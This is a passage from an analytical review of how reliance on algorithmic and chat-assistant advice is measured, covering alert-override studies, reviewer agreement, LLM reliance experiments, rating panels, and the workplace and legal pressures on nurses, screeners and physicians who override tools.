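These figures are high partly because research teams, according to Poly and colleagues, revised their criteria for each type of alert until everyone agreed on them. If the criteria say that an override is appropriate when the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, two reviewers will usually find the same answer in the chart. A high kappa then shows that they applied the rule consistently, but the rule could still be wrong.

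Agreement between reviewers was much lower in a Seoul emergency department. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse independently assess 382 alerts about drugs for which doctors often overrode alerts. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.47 on whether the alert was clinically relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded well. They resolved their disagreements by discussion.

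Two reviewers can agree on most responses and still have a low kappa when nearly all their answers are the same. If each approves 93% of responses, they will agree on 87% by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 means they agree on about 91%. But the second reviewer would confirm only about a third of the mistakes the first one found. This level of agreement may be good enough for estimating a hospital's overall rate, but not for disciplining a doctor over one decision.

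After discussion, the Seoul reviewers judged 92.4% of responses appropriate and only 7.3% of alerts relevant. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have scored about 93%. Doctors responded appropriately to 13 of the 28 relevant alerts, and inappropriately to only eight of the 348 irrelevant ones that reviewers could decide. They could clearly tell the two apart, but they still missed more than half of the relevant alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that false alerts can make overriding a habit, which would lead to misses like these.

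### What a chart leaves out

Computer logs don't always show what the doctor finally did. In Seoul, 182 of the 382 alerts came from cases that the log had classed as not overridden. When Park and colleagues read the records, they found that many doctors had removed the order and then prescribed the same drug again within 48 hours. The override rate for the whole sample was 92.9%. Some doctors may also click past a warning and act on it later. HealthExec's *JAMIA* news report describes a study of alerts for patients with acute kidney injury, in which doctors initially overrode 82% of the alerts but changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours.

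A chart is an even weaker guide to why a doctor acted. In *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements From Patients*, two reviewers agreed almost perfectly on whether clinicians had acted on an alert (kappa 0.96), but much less on the documented reasons for leaving treatment unchanged (0.45). The Seoul system didn't ask doctors for reasons, and its reviewers couldn't decide whether six of the responses were appropriate. Systems that do ask often get a standard answer. Poly and colleagues found that the most common were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A reviewer can check the claim of tolerance against past prescriptions, but "will monitor" describes something the doctor has yet to do.

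Some evidence links reviewers' judgements to patient harm. In an intensive-care study, reviewers found about four in five overrides appropriate, and the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. However, a reviewer who can see in the chart that a patient was harmed may judge the decision more harshly, which would again let hindsight affect the score.

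Reviewing only overrides also leaves out doctors who gave in to a bad alert. The method works worst when a doctor has private information, because a reviewer can consider it only if someone wrote it down. A doctor who kept a patient on a drug because of something the family said at the bedside could easily fail the review if the doctor didn't record it.

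## Measuring reliance on chat assistants when there is no single right answer

When a doctor overrides a prescribing alert, a reviewer knows what the doctor ordered, what the software advised and roughly what happened next. A conversation with a chat assistant gives the reviewer much less information. Suppose a customer-service worker asks an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), software that generates text, to answer a complaint about a late delivery. The assistant drafts an apology, an explanation of the delay and a £20 refund offer. She keeps the apology, deletes the explanation and raises the refund to £40.

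Nobody recorded what she would have written on her own, so an evaluator can't calculate a switch fraction or a weight of advice. She also adopted only part of the draft. If she had sent it unread, she would have handed over the whole task without forming a view that could differ from the assistant's. There is also no single correct reply to compare hers with, since a refund of £30 might have been just as good.

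Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that older measures of reliance don't work for chat assistants when a question has no single right answer. A user may accept an assistant's argument but reject its recommendation, and it isn't clear whether that counts as reliance. Influence can also build up over a conversation, because an early suggestion may shape the user's later questions.

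### What counts as over-reliance on a language model

Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities, either by accepting incorrect output or by delegating a decision inappropriately. One of their examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had made up. The definition works well in this example because anyone can check whether a case exists.

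One proposal for tasks without a correct output is to judge reliance by whether the user achieved the desired outcome. A user who relies on the model and succeeds has relied appropriately, and one who relies on it and fails has over-relied. A user has under-relied if they fail without the model when only relying on it would have brought success. For advice about a career or a relationship, the evaluator may have to wait weeks to learn the outcome.

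This brings back the problem of luck. If 100 equally good candidates use an assistant to polish their applications for one job, 99 of them fail and so count as having over-relied. The definition of under-reliance avoids this because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, but the definition of over-reliance doesn't. Adding the same condition would help, so that a candidate over-relied only if she would have got the job without the assistant. But nobody observes that outcome, just as nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released.

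Ibrahim and colleagues use yet another test to count over-reliance among 1,339 reported AI incidents, namely whether someone relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The tests can give different results. A worker who checks a draft carefully but misses a subtle error has accepted incorrect output, but hasn't neglected to verify it. A colleague who sends a perfect draft unread has accepted correct output without verifying it. The colleague is probably the bigger worry for an employer, even though she hasn't yet passed on an error.

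Proposed measures include tracking how much of the assistant's text users adopt from turn to turn, comparing drafts with final versions, following up later to see whether users met their goals, and running controlled studies with planted errors. The controlled studies seem the most promising for open-ended work. A complaint may have no single best reply, but a wrong delivery date is still an error, and an experimenter who plants one can see which users catch it.

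### An experiment with explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment of this kind on factual questions. They gave 308 people in the United States eight questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers generated Theta's answers in advance by asking ChatGPT to justify either the right answer or the wrong one. They also varied whether Theta explained its answer and whether it linked to sources, which they took from another service, Perplexity.

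Participants saw Theta's answer along with the question, so the experiment has no first judgements. It measures reliance as agreement:

| What Theta showed | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

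Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a designer would want.

In the first row, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which they had chosen because fewer than half the people in a pilot study got them right. If participants would have been right 40% of the time on their own, and gave way to a bare answer in 45% of disagreements whether or not Theta was right, they would agree with 67% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones, almost exactly as in the experiment. Of that 78%, 60 points would come from people who already believed the wrong answer and only 18 from people whom Theta had misled.

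On the same assumption, with sources added, people would have deferred to Theta in 56% of disagreements when it was right and about 20% when it was wrong. With an explanation alone, the figures would be 64% and 57%. These are rough estimates, since the 40% is a guess that fits the data, but they suggest that sources helped people distinguish good answers from bad more than the raw agreement rates show.

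The best design also depends on how often the assistant is right. People did best with sources alone when the assistant was wrong, and with both sources and an explanation when it was right. If they behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant, showing both would produce more correct decisions than sources alone once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time.

The benefit of sources may not carry over to everyday use. Kim and colleagues found that the links they used were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not true of every assistant's citations. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they had links but didn't open any. This difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click.

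Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would make the share about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues didn't manipulate the inconsistencies, however, so the difference between these three questions and the other nine could partly reflect how hard the questions were.

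### What the logs record

An employer usually can't plant errors in real work, so it may use the software's logs instead. The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that users accept. Like the agreement fraction, it needs no answer key, but it counts suggestions the user was about to type anyway.

Rejections are at least as hard to interpret. A programmer may reject good code because it doesn't match the style of the rest of the project, because it appeared while she was thinking about something else, or because she had already solved the problem another way. She may also use the idea in her own version of the code, and the log will then record a rejection even though she followed the advice.

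Edits contain more information. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring them with normalised edit distance, the amount of text changed relative to its length. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. A loan officer who changes "approved" to "refused" in a 200-word letter has rejected the advice completely, though she has altered only 0.5% of the words. If she keeps the decision but rewrites 120 words because she knows the applicant reads English poorly, the figure is 60%. Heavy editing can therefore mean that the draft was good but written for the wrong reader. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose comparing the meaning of the draft and the edited version sentence by sentence. This should work better for the second letter, but the evaluator would still need to know which sentence contained the decision.

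Repeated use is the weakest of these measures. Someone who asks for a new answer may have spotted a mistake or may want several versions to choose from. Someone who stops using an assistant may have failed to see its value, or may have finished the project, had confidential material to handle, or learned to do the task without help, which is a success. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting the model for one's own thinking. Frequent use might be a sign of overdependence, but it can't show whether the person should have followed any particular answer.

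### When a panel disagrees

If logs can't show whether a rejection was reasonable, an organisation might ask a panel of people to rate the assistant's answers and use the majority view as the answer key. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine the problems with this approach in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They study how developers use human ratings to check a language model that grades another model's output, but a person's decisions to accept or reject advice could be checked the same way.

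A rating task is indeterminate when more than one rating can be correct, because the instructions are ambiguous or because people disagree on principle. Suppose an assistant suggests a £20 refund, a worker changes the offer, and ten raters then judge whether £20 was suitable. Six say yes and four say no, so the majority label is "suitable". The worker counts as having rejected good advice, even though four raters also thought the offer was unsuitable.

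The votes can also hide how far the raters disagree. Guerdan and colleagues compare this forced choice with asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. Here are two invented panels with the same votes:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chose "yes" when forced | 6 | 6 |
| Chose "no" when forced | 4 | 4 |
| Considered "yes" reasonable | 7 | 6 |
| Considered "no" reasonable | 7 | 4 |

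In Panel A, three of the six who voted yes would also have accepted no, and one of the four who voted no would have accepted yes. The two answers therefore have equal support, and the majority label reflects only how people chose when they had to pick one. In Panel B, each person thinks only one answer is reasonable, so the disagreement is real. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish these cases, even if no rater makes a mistake. Adding a "maybe" option, with instructions to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable, would solve the problem for a yes-or-no question.

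The researchers tested the consequences on online comments that people had rated for toxicity, using five commercial language models as graders. The raters could give only one answer, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If the share was 20% or less, comparing the graders with the majority label picked the best one. At 30%, it picked a grader that agreed with people 55% of the time about which comments to remove, while another grader agreed 84% of the time. The usual method can therefore fail badly, but how often it does depends on this share, which ordinary ratings don't record.

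Some answers are still unacceptable. Raters lose concentration and misread instructions, and a lone dissenter may be wrong. Guerdan and colleagues' simulations suggest that collecting three ratings per item instead of one helps more than most refinements. An evaluator still has to decide what share of raters must support an answer for it to be acceptable. With a 30% threshold, the worker's rejection is acceptable to both panels, but with a 50% threshold it is acceptable only to Panel A. Guerdan and colleagues treat such thresholds as a matter of policy, so the organisation should set them before it sees whose decisions they affect.

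### Testing the recommendation instead of the answer

In a September 2026 proposal, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc try to do without an answer key by asking how widely a particular recommendation holds up. They borrow the term "warrant" from the philosophy of knowledge, where it describes how well supported a belief is.

Take their example of whether a laptop or a tablet is preferable for college students. The method puts the question to a model, then repeats it with changes and checks whether the recommendation reverses:

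| Change to the question | Rating if the recommendation reverses |
|---|---|
| None, but asked ten more times | No warrant |
| Different wording, or the options in a different order | No warrant |
| A narrower case, such as engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| A broader or related case, such as high-school students | Basic warrant |

The earliest reversal in the table determines the rating, and a recommendation that never reverses has strong warrant. Vardi and Sedoc don't regard every reversal as a fault. A model that switches between two nearly equal options gives useful information, as does Panel A's equal support for both answers.

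The ratings capture information that a model's stated confidence misses. Two models gave their confidence as 100% when asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, but both changed their answers when the question was repeated or reworded. Vardi and Sedoc also tested the method on 40 questions for which experts had decided the proper rating in advance. Ratings generally rose in the expected order, but they matched the experts' exactly in only 30% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. Whenever the experts preferred one option and the model's recommendation earned any warrant, the model had recommended the option the experts preferred.

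That is encouraging, but consistency is a poor measure of correctness. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could be rated as having strong warrant for everything. A model that had learned to treat medical spending as a sign of medical need could give the same bad recommendation however anyone phrased the question. Vardi and Sedoc's main outside check tested, on 100 other questions, whether ratings rose with agreement among people. They rose significantly for six of seven models. But people can agree on a wrong answer, as most did on Kim and colleagues' questions, or disagree when a good answer exists. Vardi and Sedoc's participants divided almost evenly over whether an electric car or a train is more energy efficient per person, while two of the models gave answers with strong warrant. The check can't show whether the people or the models had better grounds for their answers.

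The method therefore still requires a judgment, because someone has to choose which variations of the question are reasonable instead of choosing an answer key. Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "reasonable" undefined, but they insist that the choice must not depend on whether the recommendation survives. The results also depend on the model. With one model, the method found no warrant for 25 of the 100 recommendations, and with another it found none for 81.

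Evaluators also can't use the ratings to grade people, because the ratings describe only the recommendations people receive. Following a recommendation with no warrant may do no harm if both options are equally good. Rejecting one with strong warrant may be right if the person's situation was not among the few variations tested, and Vardi and Sedoc note that gaps in the list of variations can only make warrant look stronger than it is. A conditional rating is more useful, because the evaluator can ask the person which narrower case she had in mind and put that case to the model. She has some support for her decision if the recommendation reverses. Otherwise, she may have been wrong, or the model may lack information she has about her case.

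## How organisations make disagreement costly

Someone with good grounds for rejecting a tool's advice may still follow it, because overriding takes time or puts her at risk. A simple calculation shows how such costs change her choice. Let p be the chance, in her own view, that the advice is wrong, and count a wrong decision in either direction as one unit of harm. Overriding costs her c, in the same units, whatever happens afterwards. She also faces a penalty of b if she overrides good advice, and a penalty of a if she follows bad advice. If she weighs her own costs alongside the harm to others, she overrides when:

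> p × (1 + a) > (1 − p) × (1 + b) + c
>
> which means p > (1 + b + c) ÷ (2 + a + b)

Some invented values show what this does to her:

| Situation | a | b | c | How sure she must be that the tool is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No personal costs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Paperwork or sign-off for overrides | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Blame for wrong overrides only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 75% |
| Paperwork, and blame for wrong overrides only | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 85% |
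| Paperwork, and equal blame for both mistakes | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 57% |

Burdens that fall only on people who disagree with the tool push them towards agreeing with it. Strict accountability doesn't do this by itself. In the last row, she answers equally for both kinds of mistake, so being right matters more to her compared with the paperwork.

### Defaults and sign-off

The AFST, the risk score at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, combines a default with a sign-off rule. When a score triggers the high-risk protocol, the software preselects "investigate". A screener who agrees has nothing more to do, but one who thinks the child is safe has to persuade a supervisor to close the report. The low-risk protocol similarly makes it harder for a screener to investigate.

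In the tool's first years, the county called flagged reports "mandatory screen-ins", but staff still closed about a third of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of families with high enough scores rose sharply in the month the tool arrived. The default to investigate may have caused some of that rise, but screeners also started seeing the scores that month, so the data can't separate the two effects. The same problem affects the finding that screeners were more likely to investigate families with a mistaken flag than similar families without one, because a flag warns screeners as well as making the report harder to close.

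In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed hotline workers who used the AFST and found that organisational pressures and incentives helped guide how far they relied on it. Workers also saw a mismatch between the tool's aims and their own. Guerdan and colleagues report that workers overrode the AFST partly because it predicts placement in foster care over two years, whereas they were assessing whether a child was safe in the near term. A worker may accept that the score is a good prediction and still have to justify acting on something else.

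A sign-off rule can improve decisions if the supervisor knows more than the screener or asks a question she hadn't considered. It also requires somebody to be available. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional nurse, based on the experiences of real nurses, who spends a week looking for anyone able to override the hospital's scheduling software and ends up working a shift she had asked not to work. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that Wells and Park's evidence came from focus groups with 16 nurses and a workshop with about 60, all members of one union, and that they say they can't tell how common such experiences are. HCA Healthcare, which uses the scheduling software in more than 130 hospitals, replied that comments from 16 union members are not a reasonable way to measure the software's impact. That is a fair objection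 to any estimate of frequency. But if no one on duty can approve an override, c is effectively infinite, and a hospital could check for that without a survey.

### Written reasons and override rates

Asking for a written reason is a milder version of sign-off. It takes a few minutes and can preserve private information that a later reviewer would otherwise never see. But organisations tend to ask only the people who disagree. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting advice as well as rejecting it, on grounds other than that the system produced it, and that they record the justification. If both choices need a sentence of explanation, disagreeing no longer takes more paperwork than accepting. The reasons given for accepting advice might also show who had checked it.

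Monitoring works differently, because the consequences of one override depend on how many came before it. Suppose a manager questions any screener who closes more than 10% of her flagged reports, and a screener has 100 flagged reports, 15 of which concern children who are plainly safe. She can close ten without trouble, but closing an eleventh means a difficult conversation, however strong her case. She may therefore send investigators to the last five families unnecessarily. The limit doesn't affect a colleague whose reports include only five safe children.

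An agency can monitor overrides with any software that stores the default and the final decision, since those two records are enough to calculate an override rate for each member of staff. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes overrides of the AFST's defaults as regular. The rate doesn't show which overrides were right, and it doesn't have to lead to pressure on staff, since a manager could use a high rate as a reason to check the tool.

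TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports on a survey of 202 nurses that Black Book Research, a market research firm, ran in August 2026. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, and 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. About half (51%) said that data from AI systems fed into performance reviews or coaching, and 52% had changed the timing of their records or the order of care to avoid negative flags. Even if the sample were random, each figure could be off by about seven percentage points. The survey also covers staffing software and note-taking tools, so much of the data in those reviews may be unrelated to overrides.

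### Protocols and discipline in hospitals

Hospitals often attach a protocol to an alert, so a nurse who acts on doubts about the software must also depart from the protocol. Most public accounts of this concern sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

*Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a sepsis alert at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse, was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. She said hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, despite the risk of infection, and the test came back negative.

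The hospital, however, said that the protocol was recommended but not required, and that nurses face no discipline for an override "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care". Both sides may be sincere. A nurse's choice depends on the penalty she expects, so a hospital that would never punish a reasonable override can still discourage one if its staff believe otherwise. The article names no nurse whom a hospital disciplined, but this is only weak evidence that hospitals rarely punish overrides, because nurses who expect punishment will override less often.

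The negative test doesn't show that drawing blood was a mistake, because a needless test usually does much less harm than a missed case of sepsis. If a missed case is 50 times as bad as a needless test, testing makes sense whenever the chance of sepsis is above about 2%. Beebe could have been 95% sure the alert was wrong, and following the protocol would still have been right. But if the danger of infection made the test five times as harmful for a patient with leukaemia, the cut-off would rise to about 9%, and with the same confidence she would have been right to refuse. Her knowledge of the patient therefore mattered both for judging the alert and for weighing the test's risks.

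In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, recalls an elderly woman who arrived with very low blood pressure and triggered a sepsis alert. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys couldn't handle the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

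By the time Hart objected, he was refusing a colleague's order, which is harder than dismissing a message on a screen. His objection had little to do with the software's prediction. The woman may well have had sepsis (the article doesn't say). If she did, the alert was correct, but the standard treatment was still dangerous for her. An evaluator who counted giving fluids as following correct advice would record his refusal as under-reliance. This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case beyond saying that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

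### How common the restrictions are

The best-known figures come from a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States. According to Becker's, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of that group, 17% said they were allowed to override the algorithm, 31% said they were not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. About 160 nurses, or 16% of the whole sample, therefore reported both such a prompt and a restriction on overriding it.

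Becker's doesn't say how the union recruited these nurses, and people with a complaint about AI may have been more willing to respond. The union also isn't neutral. *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes it as one of the earliest and most forceful labour voices against the technology. The survey is decent evidence that some hospitals restrict overrides, or have led their nurses to think so, but it can't show what share of hospitals restrict them.

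In early 2024, National Nurses United ran a separate survey of more than 2,300 of its members. In facilities with software that scores a patient's likely outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they couldn't change a score to reflect their own judgement. A nurse who can't edit a risk score may still be free to act against it, but the restriction matters more when a decision follows directly from the score. Half of the respondents said their employers used software to estimate how ill patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need, and 69% of those nurses said the results didn't match their own assessments. If nurses can't correct that estimate, their ward may be understaffed.

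### Workload

To override the tool, a nurse might need ten minutes to examine the patient, find a doctor and argue the case. On a quiet shift, c might be 0.1, so she would override once she is 55% sure. When another patient is deteriorating, c might be 0.6 for the same ten minutes, and she would need to be 80% sure. Short staffing can therefore discourage overrides even if her employer has no rule about the tool.

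Workload can also push people to ignore advice if following it takes longer. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate every one, which took them away from patients already known to be high-risk. If a nurse gets 12 alerts in a shift, half of them false, and each takes ten minutes, she spends an hour on false alerts. Without the policy, she would be tempted to dismiss alerts unread, including the real ones. Kaiser replied that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously and that decisions remain with care teams.

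In the Black Book survey, 63% of nurses said AI tools had added tasks without removing old ones, and 55% spent more time checking or correcting AI output. An organisation that relies on staff to catch a tool's mistakes has to give them time to do so, which reduces whatever savings justified buying the tool.

### Blame after something goes wrong

Psychiatrists and other physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were also wary of the legal risk when their own assessments differed from AI recommendations. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this concern has some basis.

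In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of American adults and analysed 1,356 responses. Each participant read about a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German participants, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

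The table groups their average ratings by the dose the patient received, so the physician's treatment is the same in both columns of each pair. A higher rating means less blame.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
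| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print the German physicians' third rating as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

In 2020, a physician who went against the AI lost 1.22 points, whichever dose they gave. By 2023, the American penalty had fallen to 0.42 points. Attitudes towards AI may have changed, but the second team also worded the question differently. The German results are less consistent. German physicians clearly penalised a colleague who gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice, but not one who gave the standard dose against it. German adults showed the reverse pattern.

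Legal scholars had expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Tobia and colleagues conclude that it may encourage them to, since rejecting such advice in favour of standard care gave doctors no extra protection from liability. But every patient in the study's scenarios was harmed, so participants never judged a case in which overriding the AI saved someone, and real juries would rarely judge one either.

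Radiology adds a difference between the two kinds of mistake. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and others, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain:

| What participants were told | Share siding with the patient |
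|---|---:|
| No AI involved | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Suppose an AI flags a bleed and the radiologist thinks it is a false alarm. Going by these figures, if she overrides the AI and is wrong, she has about a three-in-four chance of losing a lawsuit. If she follows it and is wrong, the patient probably gets an unnecessary further scan and nobody sues. So she has a strong incentive to report whatever the AI flags. Her incentive to agree with the AI is weaker when it finds nothing, because half of the participants still blamed a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed.

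Hospitals and lawyers can reduce this penalty. In the version where the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third when they learned how often the AI wrongly cleared scans. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up by the same team with nearly 300 mock jurors. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. If the first review happened without the AI, the hospital would also have a record of the radiologist's first judgement, which most workplaces lack. AJMC (2026) cautions that a second reading may not help when the AI misses the abnormality.

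None of these experiments measured whether doctors change their decisions to avoid blame. Real trials, of which there have been few so far, also include expert witnesses and lawyers who argue about the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an opinion article from September 2026, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The American Nurses Association (2026) lists unclear liability as a risk of AI in nursing, along with the loss of professional judgement from relying on AI too much.

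### Reasons to limit discretion

Hospitals have good reasons to use sepsis protocols. According to UC San Diego's *Artificial intelligence has the potential to transform medical care*, sepsis kills about 350,000 people a year in the United States and is hard to diagnose because it can look like many other things. Early treatment is critical, so a rule that makes staff act at once may save patients who would have died during a delay. A protocol also protects patients from the mistakes of a nurse who is new, tired or overconfident. But its value depends on the alert that triggers it, and UC San Diego's early automated alerts were almost always wrong.

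Consistency between staff is itself a reason to make an algorithm harder to override. Human error, for which there is good evidence, is another. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied made worse decisions by overriding an algorithm, and making those overrides harder could have prevented harm to some defendants and some victims.

Making it harder to override a tool can improve or worsen decisions, depending on how accurate people's confidence is. Suppose a screener wants to override the tool for 40 families and is 60% sure about each. A sign-off rule that leads her to override only when she is at least 70% sure would stop all 40 overrides. If her confidence is accurate, the tool was wrong about 24 of the families, and the rule reduces her correct decisions from 24 to 16. If she is overconfident and the tool was wrong about only 16, the rule raises them from 16 to 24.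 She can't tell whether she is overconfident, and the agency can't easily find out, because the rule prevents the overrides that would have shown it.

How hard it is to override a tool should also depend on what the tool recommends. A hospital can reasonably require staff to give a good reason for skipping a recommended blood test. It is much harder to defend requiring one before a nurse withholds recommended fluids from a dialysis patient, because giving the fluids could kill the patient.

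### Whether reliance scores cause the pressure

Guerdan and colleagues warn that mistaken findings of under-reliance might lead organisations to push people towards a tool, but they describe this only as a possibility. For it to happen, an organisation would have to score its staff against the recorded label, conclude that they override too often, and respond by discouraging overrides.

The AFST's sign-off rule can't have started that way. The tool's label is removal within two years, so the outcomes of the first decisions made with it, in August 2016, were not complete until August 2018. The rule was already in force during the period De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, which ended in December 2017. The county could have compared screeners' older decisions with the scores the model would have given, but the flawed label would have affected that comparison too. The comparison would also have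 shown how screeners worked without a tool, not how they relied on one.

Other sources point to different causes. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) describes pressure on child welfare workers to use algorithms to standardise decisions. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) examines an agency where the law required staff to use a tool. Sepsis protocols exist because delay is dangerous. Jurors have no reliance scores, but they judge a decision by how it turned out.

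The Black Book finding that AI data feeds into performance reviews comes closest to supporting the claim. But override rates can be calculated without labelling outcomes, so correcting the labels would not remove the pressure from a manager who objects to a high rate. The evidence that pressure exists is reasonable, though much of it comes from one union and from people describing their own workplaces. There is little evidence that measurement of any kind adds to this pressure, and no workplace study described here shows that mistaken findings of under-reliance caused it.

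The weaker claim that bad labels help keep a rule in place is more plausible. Suppose an agency introduces sign-off for consistency and reviews the rule three years later. If its records look like the invented set of 200 disagreements, 60 of the 116 overrides will seem to be mistakes, and the agency will probably keep the rule or tighten it. Judged by the target outcome, only 28 were mistakes. A study could test this by following agencies that start reporting outcome-based reliance scores at different times and checking whether their override rules become stricter afterwards.

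## What happens when staff are held to the tool

The most serious public allegations that an organisation held its staff to a tool come from American health insurance. Many older Americans receive Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65, through a private "Medicare Advantage" plan. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing or rehabilitation facility, the plan can refuse to pay for the stay, or stop paying once it decides the patient no longer needs the care. UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare, one of the three largest of these insurers. In 2020 UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth, which manages such stays and built a forecasting tool called nH Predict.

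### Forecasts of how long patients need care

nH Predict compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and forecasts how many days of care that patient should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article by a critic of the industry. A database of this kind can show how long earlier patients stayed, but not how long they needed to stay. If insurers ended many of those stays too early, the forecasts will tend to be too short as well.

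In 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported on internal company documents. According to the summary of that report in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's own doctor thought.

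A 1% margin leaves very little room for judgement, since it amounts to less than five hours on a 20-day forecast. If the target applied to an employee's average instead, someone with 50 such patients could exceed the forecasts by ten days in total. One patient who needed ten more days would use up that allowance, and the employee would then have to cut a day from another patient's stay to give anyone else an extra day.

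The lawsuit that followed is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that he was done. His family disagreed and paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

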